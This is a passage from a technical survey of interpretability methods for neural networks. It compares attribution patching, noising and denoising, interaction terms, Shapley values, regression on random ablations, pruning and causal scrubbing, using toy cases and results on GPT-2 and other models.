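| Integrated gradients, all parts moved together | 3.51 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Second-order, five steps | 3.68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

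The second-order method cannot help with the true zeros, because its curvature term covers only changes to one part at a time. Zhang and Wang leave out the curvature between two parts, which is a form of interaction, because measuring it for every pair would take too much computation.

Even for single parts, the correction loses some of attribution patching's speed, because each part needs its own calculation. Zhang and Wang save computing time by correcting only estimates whose reliability score exceeds a threshold, which they suggest setting at 0.3. The score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate, and it is about 4 for the saturated attention head. On Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all parts, and only 36% of the flagged parts had errors that large.

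In GPT-2, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest true effect on the John-and-Mary task. Attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, too low for a circuit of 20 heads. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

### Corrections learned from exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) estimates the errors by sampling them. Its method, Guided-AP, can work within a single prompt. It patches a small sample of parts exactly, including parts with high and low attribution scores, and calculates the error of each estimate. It then adds the median error to the score of every unpatched part, and uses its remaining exact measurements on the parts with the highest scores.

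For example, if five sampled errors are −0.5, −0.04, −0.03, −0.03 and −0.02, the median is −0.03, so every unpatched score falls by 0.03. This correction works because attribution patching tends to err in the same direction for many parts on a given prompt.

On Gemma-2-9B, whose layers have up to 14,336 neurons, Guided-AP made 256 exact measurements per layer and had 17% to 26% less error than a method that used the same computing time to patch only the highest-scoring neurons. Its error was 11% to 24% lower on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower on Qwen3-32B.

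A method can lower its average error and still miss important parts. The median is barely affected by rare, large errors like the −0.5 above, and an important neuron with a score near zero would have such an error. Every unpatched neuron also receives the same shift, so this neuron's score stays level with those of the unimportant neurons around it. On Gemma, both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the improvement mostly made the estimates of smaller effects more accurate.

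Guided-AP can also learn a separate correction for each part from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, estimating each head's average effect over a task. The corrections cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on the John-and-Mary task in Qwen2.5-7B.

The paper suggests that selection bias may be responsible, because the method chose which heads to measure by the size of their attribution scores. On factual completion, it measured only 13% to 18% of the heads and left the others uncorrected. A head whose score is wrongly close to zero on most prompts is therefore among the least likely to be corrected. Measuring heads at random would avoid this bias, but more of the measurements would go to heads that do nothing.

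Both versions of Guided-AP learn from patches of single parts, so they can correct estimation errors but can't change a zero score that is accurate for the part alone. In case C, patching u alone has exactly zero effect, which matches its attribution score, so the method has no error to learn from.

### How closely attribution agrees with patching

Comparisons between attribution and patching have given very different results. Syed and colleagues compared the two for every connection in their small documentation model. Attribution scores explained only 27% of the variation in patching effects and were, on average, about twice as large as they should have been. Yet the circuits they built from attribution scores generally matched circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand more closely than circuits from an automated search based on patching did. A rough ranking can be enough to recover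 most of a known circuit, but the known circuits may leave out parts whose effects a single patch does not reveal.

In Zhang and Wang's experiments, the rank correlation between the two methods ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 for factual statements on Gemma-2-2B. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects. Despite the higher rank correlation on Gemma, the average error on its five most important parts was 52%, so the two methods can rank parts similarly but give very different effect sizes.

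The widest gap comes from robotics. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", replacing an object's name or deleting the text. They then estimated how each layer's attention output affected the predicted movement and checked a subset of the layers by patching.

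| Model | Correlation of effects | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

Attribution was an excellent substitute for patching in GR00T N1.7 but nearly useless in π0.5. The two methods disagreed most in four layers of π0.5 when the instruction's direction changed. Attribution gave scores between 0.0002 and 0.0013 there, while patching found effects of −0.05 to −0.35. These are estimation errors, since a single patch revealed the effects. Excluding the direction changes raised the rank correlation to 0.251, but the correlation of effects stayed below 0.1.

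Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation may be responsible, but they did not test this. The two models differ in how language reaches the part that plans movements, and in several other ways, so the comparison does not identify the cause. Wulff and Cangelosi also patched the attention output of whole layers. Kramár and colleagues had expected attribution patching to be less reliable for large parts, because replacing more of the network at once makes a nonlinear response more likely. The size of the patches may have contributed to the errors in π0.5, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of patch gave almost perfect agreement in GR00T N1.7.

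## Interaction effects and Shapley values

Redundant parts become visible when a researcher removes them together and compares the result with their separate removals. The comparison gives the interaction of the two parts. Let the effect of a removal be the original output minus the output afterwards, so that a positive effect means the part was raising the output. Then:

interaction of u and v = effect of removing both − effect of removing u − effect of removing v

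The table also includes the AND-gate version of case C, y = 10 + min(u, v).

| Case | Effect of removing u | Effect of removing the other part | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cancelling pair | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, cancelling paths | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| C, redundant pair | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D, standby part | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| AND gate | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The interaction also equals the change in one part's effect when the other is removed. In case B, removing u normally does nothing, but if w has already been removed, it lowers the output from 13 to 10. The interaction is 3 in all three cases where single removal misses u. Parts can still matter when their interaction is zero. In case A, the interaction is zero because u adds 3 whether or not v is there, but single removal finds both parts.

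Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a positive interaction in GPT-2 small when the model had to complete a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating one early MLP lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the next one lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum of the separate effects, 0.891, by an interaction of 0.216.

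### Reading the sign

Some researchers start with the parts absent and add them, which reverses the sign of the interaction. In case C, adding u alone, v alone, or both raises the output by 3. The joint effect of redundant parts is therefore smaller than the sum of their individual effects when they are added, and larger than that sum when they are removed.

The two conventions are easy to mix up. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and selected MLP neurons in medical language models, separately and together. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806 less than the sum of the separate effects, a shortfall of about a quarter, which the paper interprets as redundancy. In the small cases, however, a shortfall after removals is the pattern of an AND gate, where removing either part alone does all the damage. The paper treats the result as a single measurement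 that still needs replication.

The sign also depends on the metric. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Removing six of these heads together had only 0.17 to 0.24 of the effect expected from removing them separately, which the paper attributes to heads compensating for each other. The study scores heads by KL divergence, which is never negative. With such a metric, each separate removal in case A has a positive effect and the joint removal has none, so a cancelling pair would also make the joint effect much smaller than expected.

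### The interaction inside a single patch

Interactions affect experiments even when a researcher patches only one component. Noising and denoising change the same component, but the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt in one case and the corrupted prompt in the other. In June 2026 Vaidvanathan and colleagues derived how the two results differ. Write Y(prompt, source) for the output when the network runs on one prompt and the component takes its value from the source prompt:

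denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

interaction term = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Noising therefore measures the denoising effect plus the interaction term. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, because only the component carries information from the clean prompt. The interaction term measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

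Suppose the corrupted prompt sets both parts in case C to zero. Denoising u then has an effect of 3 and noising u has none, so the interaction term is −3. In the AND gate, denoising u has no effect and noising u has an effect of 3, so the term is +3. These effects are why Heimersheim and Nanda advise noising for AND gates and denoising for OR gates. The term is the effect of u with its partner minus the effect of u without it. The pair interaction in the table above subtracts in the opposite order, so it has the opposite sign.

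In cases B and D, patching u leaves the output unchanged on both prompts, because the later part compensates each time. All four runs give the same output, so the interaction term is zero even though the pair interaction is 3. A researcher who runs both noising and denoising on u will still miss it.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the term:

|interaction term| ≤ distance the component moves × distance the rest of the stream moves × maximum curvature

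The distances are the changes in the component's output and in the rest of the residual stream between the two prompts. The curvature is how quickly the slope of the model's output with respect to the component's output changes as the rest of the stream changes. Suppose the model's output is the product of two numbers, one from the component and one from the rest of the stream. If the corrupted prompt lowers them from 2 and 3 to zero, the four runs give 6, 0, 0 and 0, so the term is 6. This equals the distances, 2 and 3, multiplied by the curvature, 1. If everything after the component is linear, the curvature and the term are both zero, however far apart the prompts are.

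How closely noising and denoising agree therefore depends on the choice of prompts. In GPT-2 small, their rankings of the attention heads had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task in which the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it replaced all the names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation when all the names were replaced was only 0.15.

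Similar prompts make the two rankings agree more closely, but they can also cause both to miss heads. Noising ranked none of the circuit's four induction heads in the top 26 when names were swapped, but ranked one of them second when names were replaced. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so it changes less of what these heads detect.

Interactions are much rarer in some of the models that researchers use to test their methods. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, so the correct circuit is known in advance. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found no interaction term above 0.00001 for any component or pair of inputs. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most effects are additive. A method can do well on such programs even if it can't handle the interactions in a trained model.

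### Interactions in the IOI circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, replacing all the names in the corrupted prompt. The table shows the average effects of six heads on the logit difference.

| Head | Type | Denoising | Interaction term | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
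| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.254 | 0.706 | 0.960 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect, but the interaction term offsets almost nine tenths of it, so noising ranks the head 12th. Head 9.6 has the second-largest denoising effect, but the interaction term more than offsets it. Noising therefore ranks head 9.6 142nd of 144, which makes it look like one of the most harmful heads in the model.

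Copy suppression may explain part of this difference. Negative heads suppress a predicted name by attending to its earlier occurrence. The corrupted prompt does not contain "Mary", so when denoising inserts a name mover's output there, the negative heads have no earlier occurrence to attend to. In the clean prompt, they can attend to "Mary", so removing the name mover also removes some of the suppression it causes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that head 10.7 stops hurting performance once all three name movers are removed.

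Ranking heads by the denoising effect misses different heads. Nine heads in the circuit help detect which name is repeated. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising effect, but only one does by denoising effect, in 19th place. Restoring the signal that "John" is repeated does little when the later heads are processing a prompt about other people.

Ablating the circuit's 26 heads together lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation lowered it less than the smaller one on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but when the circuit is ablated they favour the wrong name and lower it by 1.08. The interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52.

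Backup name movers should have positive interactions with the name movers they replace. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the effects of three of the four backups that most resemble them changed by at most 0.02. The effect of head 10.2, a backup that copies both names, grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of another backup, head 11.2, went from −0.36 to +0.24. The original study selected the backups by their direct effects after a mean ablation, whereas these are total effects under resampling, so the two sets of results need not match.

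The interaction terms would have been misleading about the backups. The three unresponsive heads have negative terms, as expected of redundant parts, while the terms of heads 10.2 and 11.2 are close to zero. A single head's term combines its interactions with everything else that the prompt changes, so it does not identify which component the head interacts with.

For the same reason, the AND/OR reading of noising and denoising covers only some of these relationships. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interaction terms. But all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a head that helps detect the repetition have negative interactions, as in an AND gate. The eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover all have positive interactions. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 changes the effect of head 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62. This resembles case B, where removing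 u changes the effect of w from −3 to zero.

### Responses and limits

Two mechanisms can produce an interaction. In cases B and D, the output is a plain sum of the parts, and the interaction arises because the later part responds when u disappears. In case C, neither part responds, and the interaction comes from the limit on their sum. To distinguish the two mechanisms, a researcher can set both parts' outputs by hand in every run, so that neither part can respond. The interaction is then still 3 in case C but zero in cases B and D.

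Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ran this test on S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. They gave each pair of heads 256 combinations of outputs from other prompts, and compared the name mover's effect before and after changing the S-inhibition head. In the median run, the root-mean-square change across combinations was 2.62% of the effect's typical size. The largest change in a run was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also met the size criteria they had set in advance.

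The two heads' outputs therefore combine almost additively on the tested prompts. This is compatible with S-inhibition heads' known role of changing where the name movers attend. Setting the name mover's output by hand prevents it from responding to the S-inhibition head, so any large interaction between the two heads would have to come from that response.

Kadu and colleagues also show why no amount of single patching can replace such a test. In case B, compare the true formula with one that has an extra term:

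y = 10 + u + w

y = 10 + u + w + (u − 3)(u + w)

Changing only u leaves u + w at zero because w changes in response, and changing only w leaves u − 3 at zero. Both formulas therefore predict the same output for any patch of one part. If a researcher removes u and holds w at −3, however, the first formula gives 7 and the second gives 16.

The problem grows with the number of parts. A formula that multiplies at most three activations has 10 adjustable terms for two parts. If the later part responds linearly to the earlier one, single patches determine 7 of these terms and leave 30% undetermined. With five parts there are 56 terms, and single patches determine at most 16, leaving at least 71% undetermined. Kadu and colleagues fitted such a formula to single patches on the real heads and used it to predict the interactions. Its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting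 zero.

### Shapley values

An interaction belongs to a pair, but researchers usually want one score for each part. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, is a standard way to calculate one. Start with every part removed, add the parts back one at a time in a random order, and record how much the output rises when u is added. The Shapley value of u is the average rise over all possible orders. For n parts, this is:

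value of u = sum over all sets S without u of weight(S) × (output with S and u present − output with only S present)

weight(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here |S| is the number of parts in S, and the weight is the share of orders in which exactly those parts come before u. With only two parts, u comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half:

| Case | Rise if u comes first | Rise if u comes second | Value of u | Value of the other part |
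|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cancelling pair | 3 | 3 | +3 | −3 |
| B, cancelling paths | 3 | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| C, redundant pair | 3 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| D, standby part | 3 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Every part has a nonzero Shapley value in these cases, while single removal and the interaction each give zero in at least one of them. With two parts, a part's Shapley value is the effect of removing it plus half the interaction. In case B, for example, the Shapley value of w is −3 + 1.5 = −1.5.

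*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies the method to models that answer questions about images, lists the four properties that define the Shapley value, the only score that has all four. The values add up to the difference between the full output and the output with everything removed. Two interchangeable parts get equal values. A part that never changes the output gets zero. If the output is the sum of two quantities, a part's value is the sum of its values for each.

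Shapley values cannot distinguish case C from case D, because both cases give the same output for every combination of removals. The standby part in case D scores 1.5, the same as u, although it contributed nothing on the ordinary run. A Shapley value averages a part's contribution over many altered networks, most of which never occur in normal use.

The result also depends on which parts the researcher includes as players. If u is the only player in case B, w responds freely and the output is 10 with or without u, so u scores zero. The same happens in cases C and D if the partner is not a player. A Shapley analysis of attention heads alone will therefore miss a head whose output a later MLP cancels.

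When many parts are redundant, each one's score is lower. If ten parts could each supply the full 3 in case C, only the first one added would raise the output, so each would score 0.3. All ten would then rank below an unrelated part with an effect of 0.7, although removing the ten together would lower the output by 3.

Any part that never affects the output has a Shapley value of zero, but so can a part that single removal detects. Suppose the output is 13 when exactly one of u and v is present and 10 otherwise. Both are present in the ordinary run, so removing either one raises the output by 3. Adding u first raises the output by 3 and adding it second lowers it by 3, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is zero. The same is true of v.

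### Neurons and lesions

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, used Shapley values to score the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a unit that detects one pattern across the whole image. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also found filters responsible for biased predictions in face recognition and for vulnerability to deliberately altered images, and removing those filters repaired the models. These results are good evidence that filters with high values matter, but they do not test whether filters with low values can be ignored.

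Neuroscientists had faced the same problem with lesion studies, in which they disable part of an animal's brain and record what it can no longer do. In 1966 James Sprague reported that cats stopped responding to objects on one side after losing visual cortex in the opposite hemisphere. Removing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the side opposite the cortical damage restored the responses. Similarly, removing the remaining 118 heads of GPT-2 small recovers some of the loss from removing the IOI circuit.

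In 2004 Alon Keinan and colleagues proposed using Shapley values to analyse experiments with multiple lesions. They demonstrated the method on a simulated nervous system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated brain regions. Testing many combinations is harder in animals than in language models, where a researcher can remove a set of parts, restore them exactly and quickly try another set.

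### Regression on random ablations

Another way to score parts in many contexts is to remove random sets and fit a model to the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version COAR, for component attribution via regression. For each input it works as follows:

1. Choose a random 5% or 10% of the components, ablate them together and record the output.
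2. Repeat this many thousands of times with new random sets.
3. Use linear regression to find one score per component, such that adding up the scores of the ablated components predicts the change in output as well as possible.

The regression does not assume that other components are intact, so it can give a nonzero score to a part that single removal misses. For two parts, if the researcher removes each one independently with probability p, the score of u approaches:

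score of u = effect of removing u + p × interaction

In case C, u scores only 0.3 when p is 10%, because v is also missing in a tenth of the runs that remove u. At 50%, the score is 1.5, the same as the Shapley value. At 10%, the scores of u and v add up to 0.6, far below the effect of 3 from removing both. A sum of separate scores cannot represent an interaction, even if each score includes the interaction's average effect.

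Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers:

| Model | Components | Share ablated in each run | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision Transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

They then ablated new random sets and compared the predicted outputs with the real ones. In all three models and at every set size they tried, COAR's predictions correlated more strongly on average with the real outputs than predictions based on single removals or gradients did. This shows that single removals poorly predict what happens when many components are missing. It is weaker evidence that COAR finds individual redundant components, because a good prediction for a random set can come mostly from components with large separate effects.

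COAR takes 2 to 22 runs per component for a single image, compared with one for single removal. Regression can also recover Shapley values. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* describes KernelSHAP, which weights each set of parts in the regression so that the scores are exactly the Shapley values if the regression covers all the sets.

### Searching without trying every combination

Exact Shapley values require the output for every set of parts. There are 2ⁿ sets for n parts, so 10 heads require 1,024 runs per prompt and 20 heads require more than a million. Measuring only pairs takes fewer runs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of n. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs.

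Measuring only pairwise interactions can also miss effects. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, consider a model whose output is 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If one input is random, the average output is ½ whatever the other two are, so no pair has an effect without the third. Some standard pair scores are therefore zero. Others spread the three-way effect across the pairs as values of ¼ or −¼, which look like ordinary pair interactions.

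Aghilar and colleagues instead record how much a part contributes in its best and worst contexts. They ran all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads in GPT-2. Head 9.9 scored −0.05 when patched alone but contributed 0.53 in the most favourable of the 512 settings of the other nine heads. For head 4.11, the figures were −0.02 and 0.44. But taking the best of 512 settings is a lenient test. For nine of the ten heads, the maximum exceeded the score from patching alone by more than 0.4, so a large maximum hardly distinguishes one head from another.

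For larger numbers of parts, they sample subsets and reuse the same random replacement values in the four runs used to compute each interaction, so that some of the noise cancels. On synthetic data with eight inputs and known interactions, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.91. Ghorbani and Zou also used sampling, but their algorithm looks only for the neurons with the largest Shapley values, and it found them orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods that estimated every value. It saves the most computation on low-scoring neurons, including any that score low because they have many redundant copies.

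Some researchers avoid joint removals by calculating interactions from activity. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores each attention head by its single term plus half of each pair term that includes it, which omits interactions among three or more heads. It calculates these terms from the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, or how varied they are, so the scores do not measure effects on the output. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks heads by a similar information measure, then tests the ranking by adding noise to heads. Adding noise to the top quarter reduced performance much more than adding it to random heads, but this comparison does not test whether the ranking finds heads that removing one at a time misses.

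Second derivatives measure how the gradient for one part changes as the other part moves, so they can estimate pair effects with less compute. In case C, however, both the gradients and the second derivatives are zero.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, compared several interaction methods on small networks for which they knew which inputs should interact. The first network classified strings by whether they began with two identical symbols, so only the first two inputs should interact. The second classified strings by whether their brackets matched. A score of 1 means a method always ranked the right pairs highest, and random ranking gives about 0.5.

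| Method | Identical symbols, zero baseline | Identical symbols, baseline from valid strings | Brackets, zero baseline | Brackets, each replaced by the other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint removal of a pair | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.555 | 1.000 |

The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value from single inputs to pairs. In Jumelet and Zuidema's tests, both methods worked perfectly with a suitable baseline and poorly with a baseline of zeros. Second derivatives, which need no baseline, scored 0.93 on the identical-symbols task but only 0.413 on the brackets task. Jumelet and Zuidema tested inputs rather than internal components, but the choice of baseline affects joint removals inside a network for the same reasons it affects single removals.

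A researcher who suspects certain heads can remove them first and then test every other component once, as Wang and colleagues did when they discovered the backup name movers. This takes n further runs instead of n², but it finds only components that interact with the chosen heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest grouping components by function before testing combinations. Other methods search directly for the set of components whose removal does the most damage.

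Using both noising and denoising takes only twice as many experiments as using one. Chen and colleagues applied both to the connections between components. They labeled a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising found it, an OR gate if only denoising found it, and an adder if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component in GPT-2 small. Removing one connection had little effect for OR gates. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and considerably more damage than removing one for adders.

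They also compared circuits with the same number of connections on three tasks. Removing a circuit found by both methods damaged performance more than removing one found by noising alone, which suggests that the first circuit included more of the redundant connections. The two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well on their own, so a faithfulness test would not have detected the difference.

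The labels depend on how many connections each method keeps. If noising keeps more than denoising, some adder connections appear in only one of the two circuits and look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the same number for both methods. Testing connections instead of whole components also reveals u in cases B and D, as path patching does.

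## Circuits found by removing many parts at once

Pruning searches for a small set of parts that is enough to produce a behaviour, instead of scoring parts one at a time. The search keeps a few parts, ablates all the others together, and requires the behaviour to survive. In cases C and D, single removal finds neither part, but pruning has to keep one of them because the output falls if both are missing.

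However, pruning misses the cancelling pair in case A, which single removal detects. The output stays at 10 when both parts are removed, so a search for small circuits will discard both.

### Why a search finds sets that cancel

The more parts a network has, the more sets of parts it has whose effects cancel out. Suppose 40 parts affect an output, 22 by adding 1 and 18 by subtracting 1, so the total is 4. Removing any one part changes the total by 1. The smallest circuits with a total of 4 keep four positive parts and discard the other 18 positive parts and all 18 negative ones, whose contributions add up to zero. There are 7,315 ways to choose the four, so two searches can return circuits that score equally well but have no parts in common.

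By removing the right parts, a search can also reach any whole number from −18 to 22. A search for a circuit with a total of 15 will find one, even though the full network gives 4. The algorithm can find sets of parts that cancel without looking for them, and a preference for small circuits favours these sets because they let the search discard more parts. Oskin found that direct contributions to a prediction largely cancel, so real networks probably contain many such sets.

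Two common checks do not reveal the problem. The four parts are sufficient, since they give 4 by themselves, and they are necessary, since removing them from the full network lowers the total to 0. A researcher would have to remove only some of the other 36 parts to discover that they matter.

### Circuits pruned from weight-sparse models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make pruned circuits easier to understand by training transformers with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They trained the models on Python code, and in the sparsest ones about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

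They then pruned the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Each node had an on/off switch, where a node was a neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or write to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixed its activation at its average value. An optimiser adjusted the switches to lower both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

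These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The one for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine connections. Gao and colleagues checked that the circuits were sufficient and necessary, but the four parts above would pass both checks too. They had better evidence for a circuit that closes nested lists. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so they predicted that the signal would become too weak in long lists. The full model did fail on longer lists, so their prediction from the circuit held for the whole network on new inputs.

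An informal replication in February 2026 found that such circuits can also be misleading. The experimenter trained weight-sparse models on short stories and pruned them with a similar algorithm, but used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. The main result mostly held up, since the weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model.

In one task, the model had to follow a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she". The experimenter then replaced the right answers with nonsense ones, "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy. For the real task, a circuit of only about 10 nodes reached a similar loss, so the learned behaviour was easier to extract. But a researcher who saw only the 30-node circuit would wrongly conclude that the model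 had learned the nonsense rule.

Another task used phrases such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name, without using the first. The experimenter pruned one model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. The full model answered 81% of these same-gender prompts correctly, so it must have used the first name.

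Some parts also worked differently after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last word back to the name. In a pruned circuit for the pronoun task, the same head attended equally to every word, because pruning had removed everything that directs its attention. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, which it did not do in the full model.

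These results are good evidence that the circuits were unfaithful, but they do not establish why. One developer of parameter decomposition, a method that splits up a network's weights, replied that a search can remove important nodes whose effects cancel in exactly the way the task requires. This would explain the nonsense circuit, as it does the total of 15 above. Testing this explanation would have required restoring some of the discarded nodes without the others, which the experiment did not do.

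Normalisation also contributed to the problem. Pruning shrank the final residual stream, so normalisation enlarged the contributions of the few remaining nodes. When the experimenter fixed the normalisation divisor at its full-model value, the circuits needed many more nodes. These larger circuits did better on same-gender prompts in a large model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the divisor did not solve the problem.

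### Causal scrubbing

Pruning identifies only which parts a behaviour needs. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter test, in which a researcher must also explain what each important part computes. The test then replaces activations with their values on other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference.

Suppose an explanation claims that one part checks whether the first number in the input is above 3, that another checks the second number, and that the output depends on whether either check succeeds. On the input (5, 6, 7), the first part's activation can be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. Parts that the explanation leaves out can take their values from any input. Working back from the output, the procedure makes all these replacements together and measures the average loss:

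share recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

The random loss is the loss after shuffling the model's answers among the inputs. Redwood Research applied the test to induction heads in a two-layer model. The simplest explanation recovered 35% of the performance, while a revised one that let information take more routes recovered 86%.

Causal scrubbing can expose an incomplete explanation, but a false one can still pass. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, built small computations with known steps and looked for false explanations that would score well. Some passed only because they lacked detail, without any effects cancelling. For example, if an explanation says that part of the network sorts a list, the test accepts any sorting method.

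They call the more serious failure "cancellation", but the effects cancel across inputs, as in case E, and not between parts of a network. One of their examples adds up a list of numbers and then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. The last number is always +1 or −1. A false explanation says that this number doesn't matter, so the test replaces it at random:

| Last number | Replacement | Share of runs | Error |
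|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |
| either | the same | 50% | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the performance. Scheurer and colleagues recommend examining the loss on each input, which would reveal the changes.

That remedy fails when parts cancel within the network. In the published discussion of the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, one of the method's developers describes a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). An explanation that includes only one sin(x) gives the right output for every input but omits two parts that cancel. Redwood Research mentions the negative name movers of GPT-2 small as a real risk of this kind, since leaving them out can hide the fact that helpful parts are missing too.

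Replacing parts of a network independently can also create cancellation that was not there before, which makes the scrubbed model look better than the real one. If two errors in a network are always equal, each +1 or −1, their sum is +2 or −2 and its average square is 4. Replacing the errors independently lowers the average square to 2, because they then have opposite signs half the time and cancel.

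The other failure comes from an imaginary game in the appendix. A model guesses the answers to easy questions and declines hard ones. According to a false explanation, it answers the hard ones correctly. The test may then replace a refusal with a correct guess from an easy question. Under the game's scoring rules, this raises the average score from 0.25 to about 2.6, although no contributions cancel.

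Redwood Research suggests testing an explanation with an adversary, which adds the details that would change the estimated performance most. In the sine example, adding only the negative term would expose the omission. The proposal is incomplete because the adversary may divide the network into parts that do not fit the original explanation, and the appendix gives no general way to combine the two divisions.

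### Testing every combination of removals

Ablation-based parameter decomposition uses a similar test to define the parts. It splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components that add up to the original weights. The network should need only a few of these components on any one input.

Joint removal is too weak a test to detect components whose effects cancel out. Suppose a network has a single weight of 5, split into three components that add up to it, a = 5, b = 5 and c = −5. Component a alone reproduces the network, so removing b and c together changes nothing, but removing only c raises the weight to 10 and removing only b lowers it to 0. One could similarly split any network into components that have nothing to do with how it works, by adding a last component that makes up the difference between their sum and the network's actual weights.

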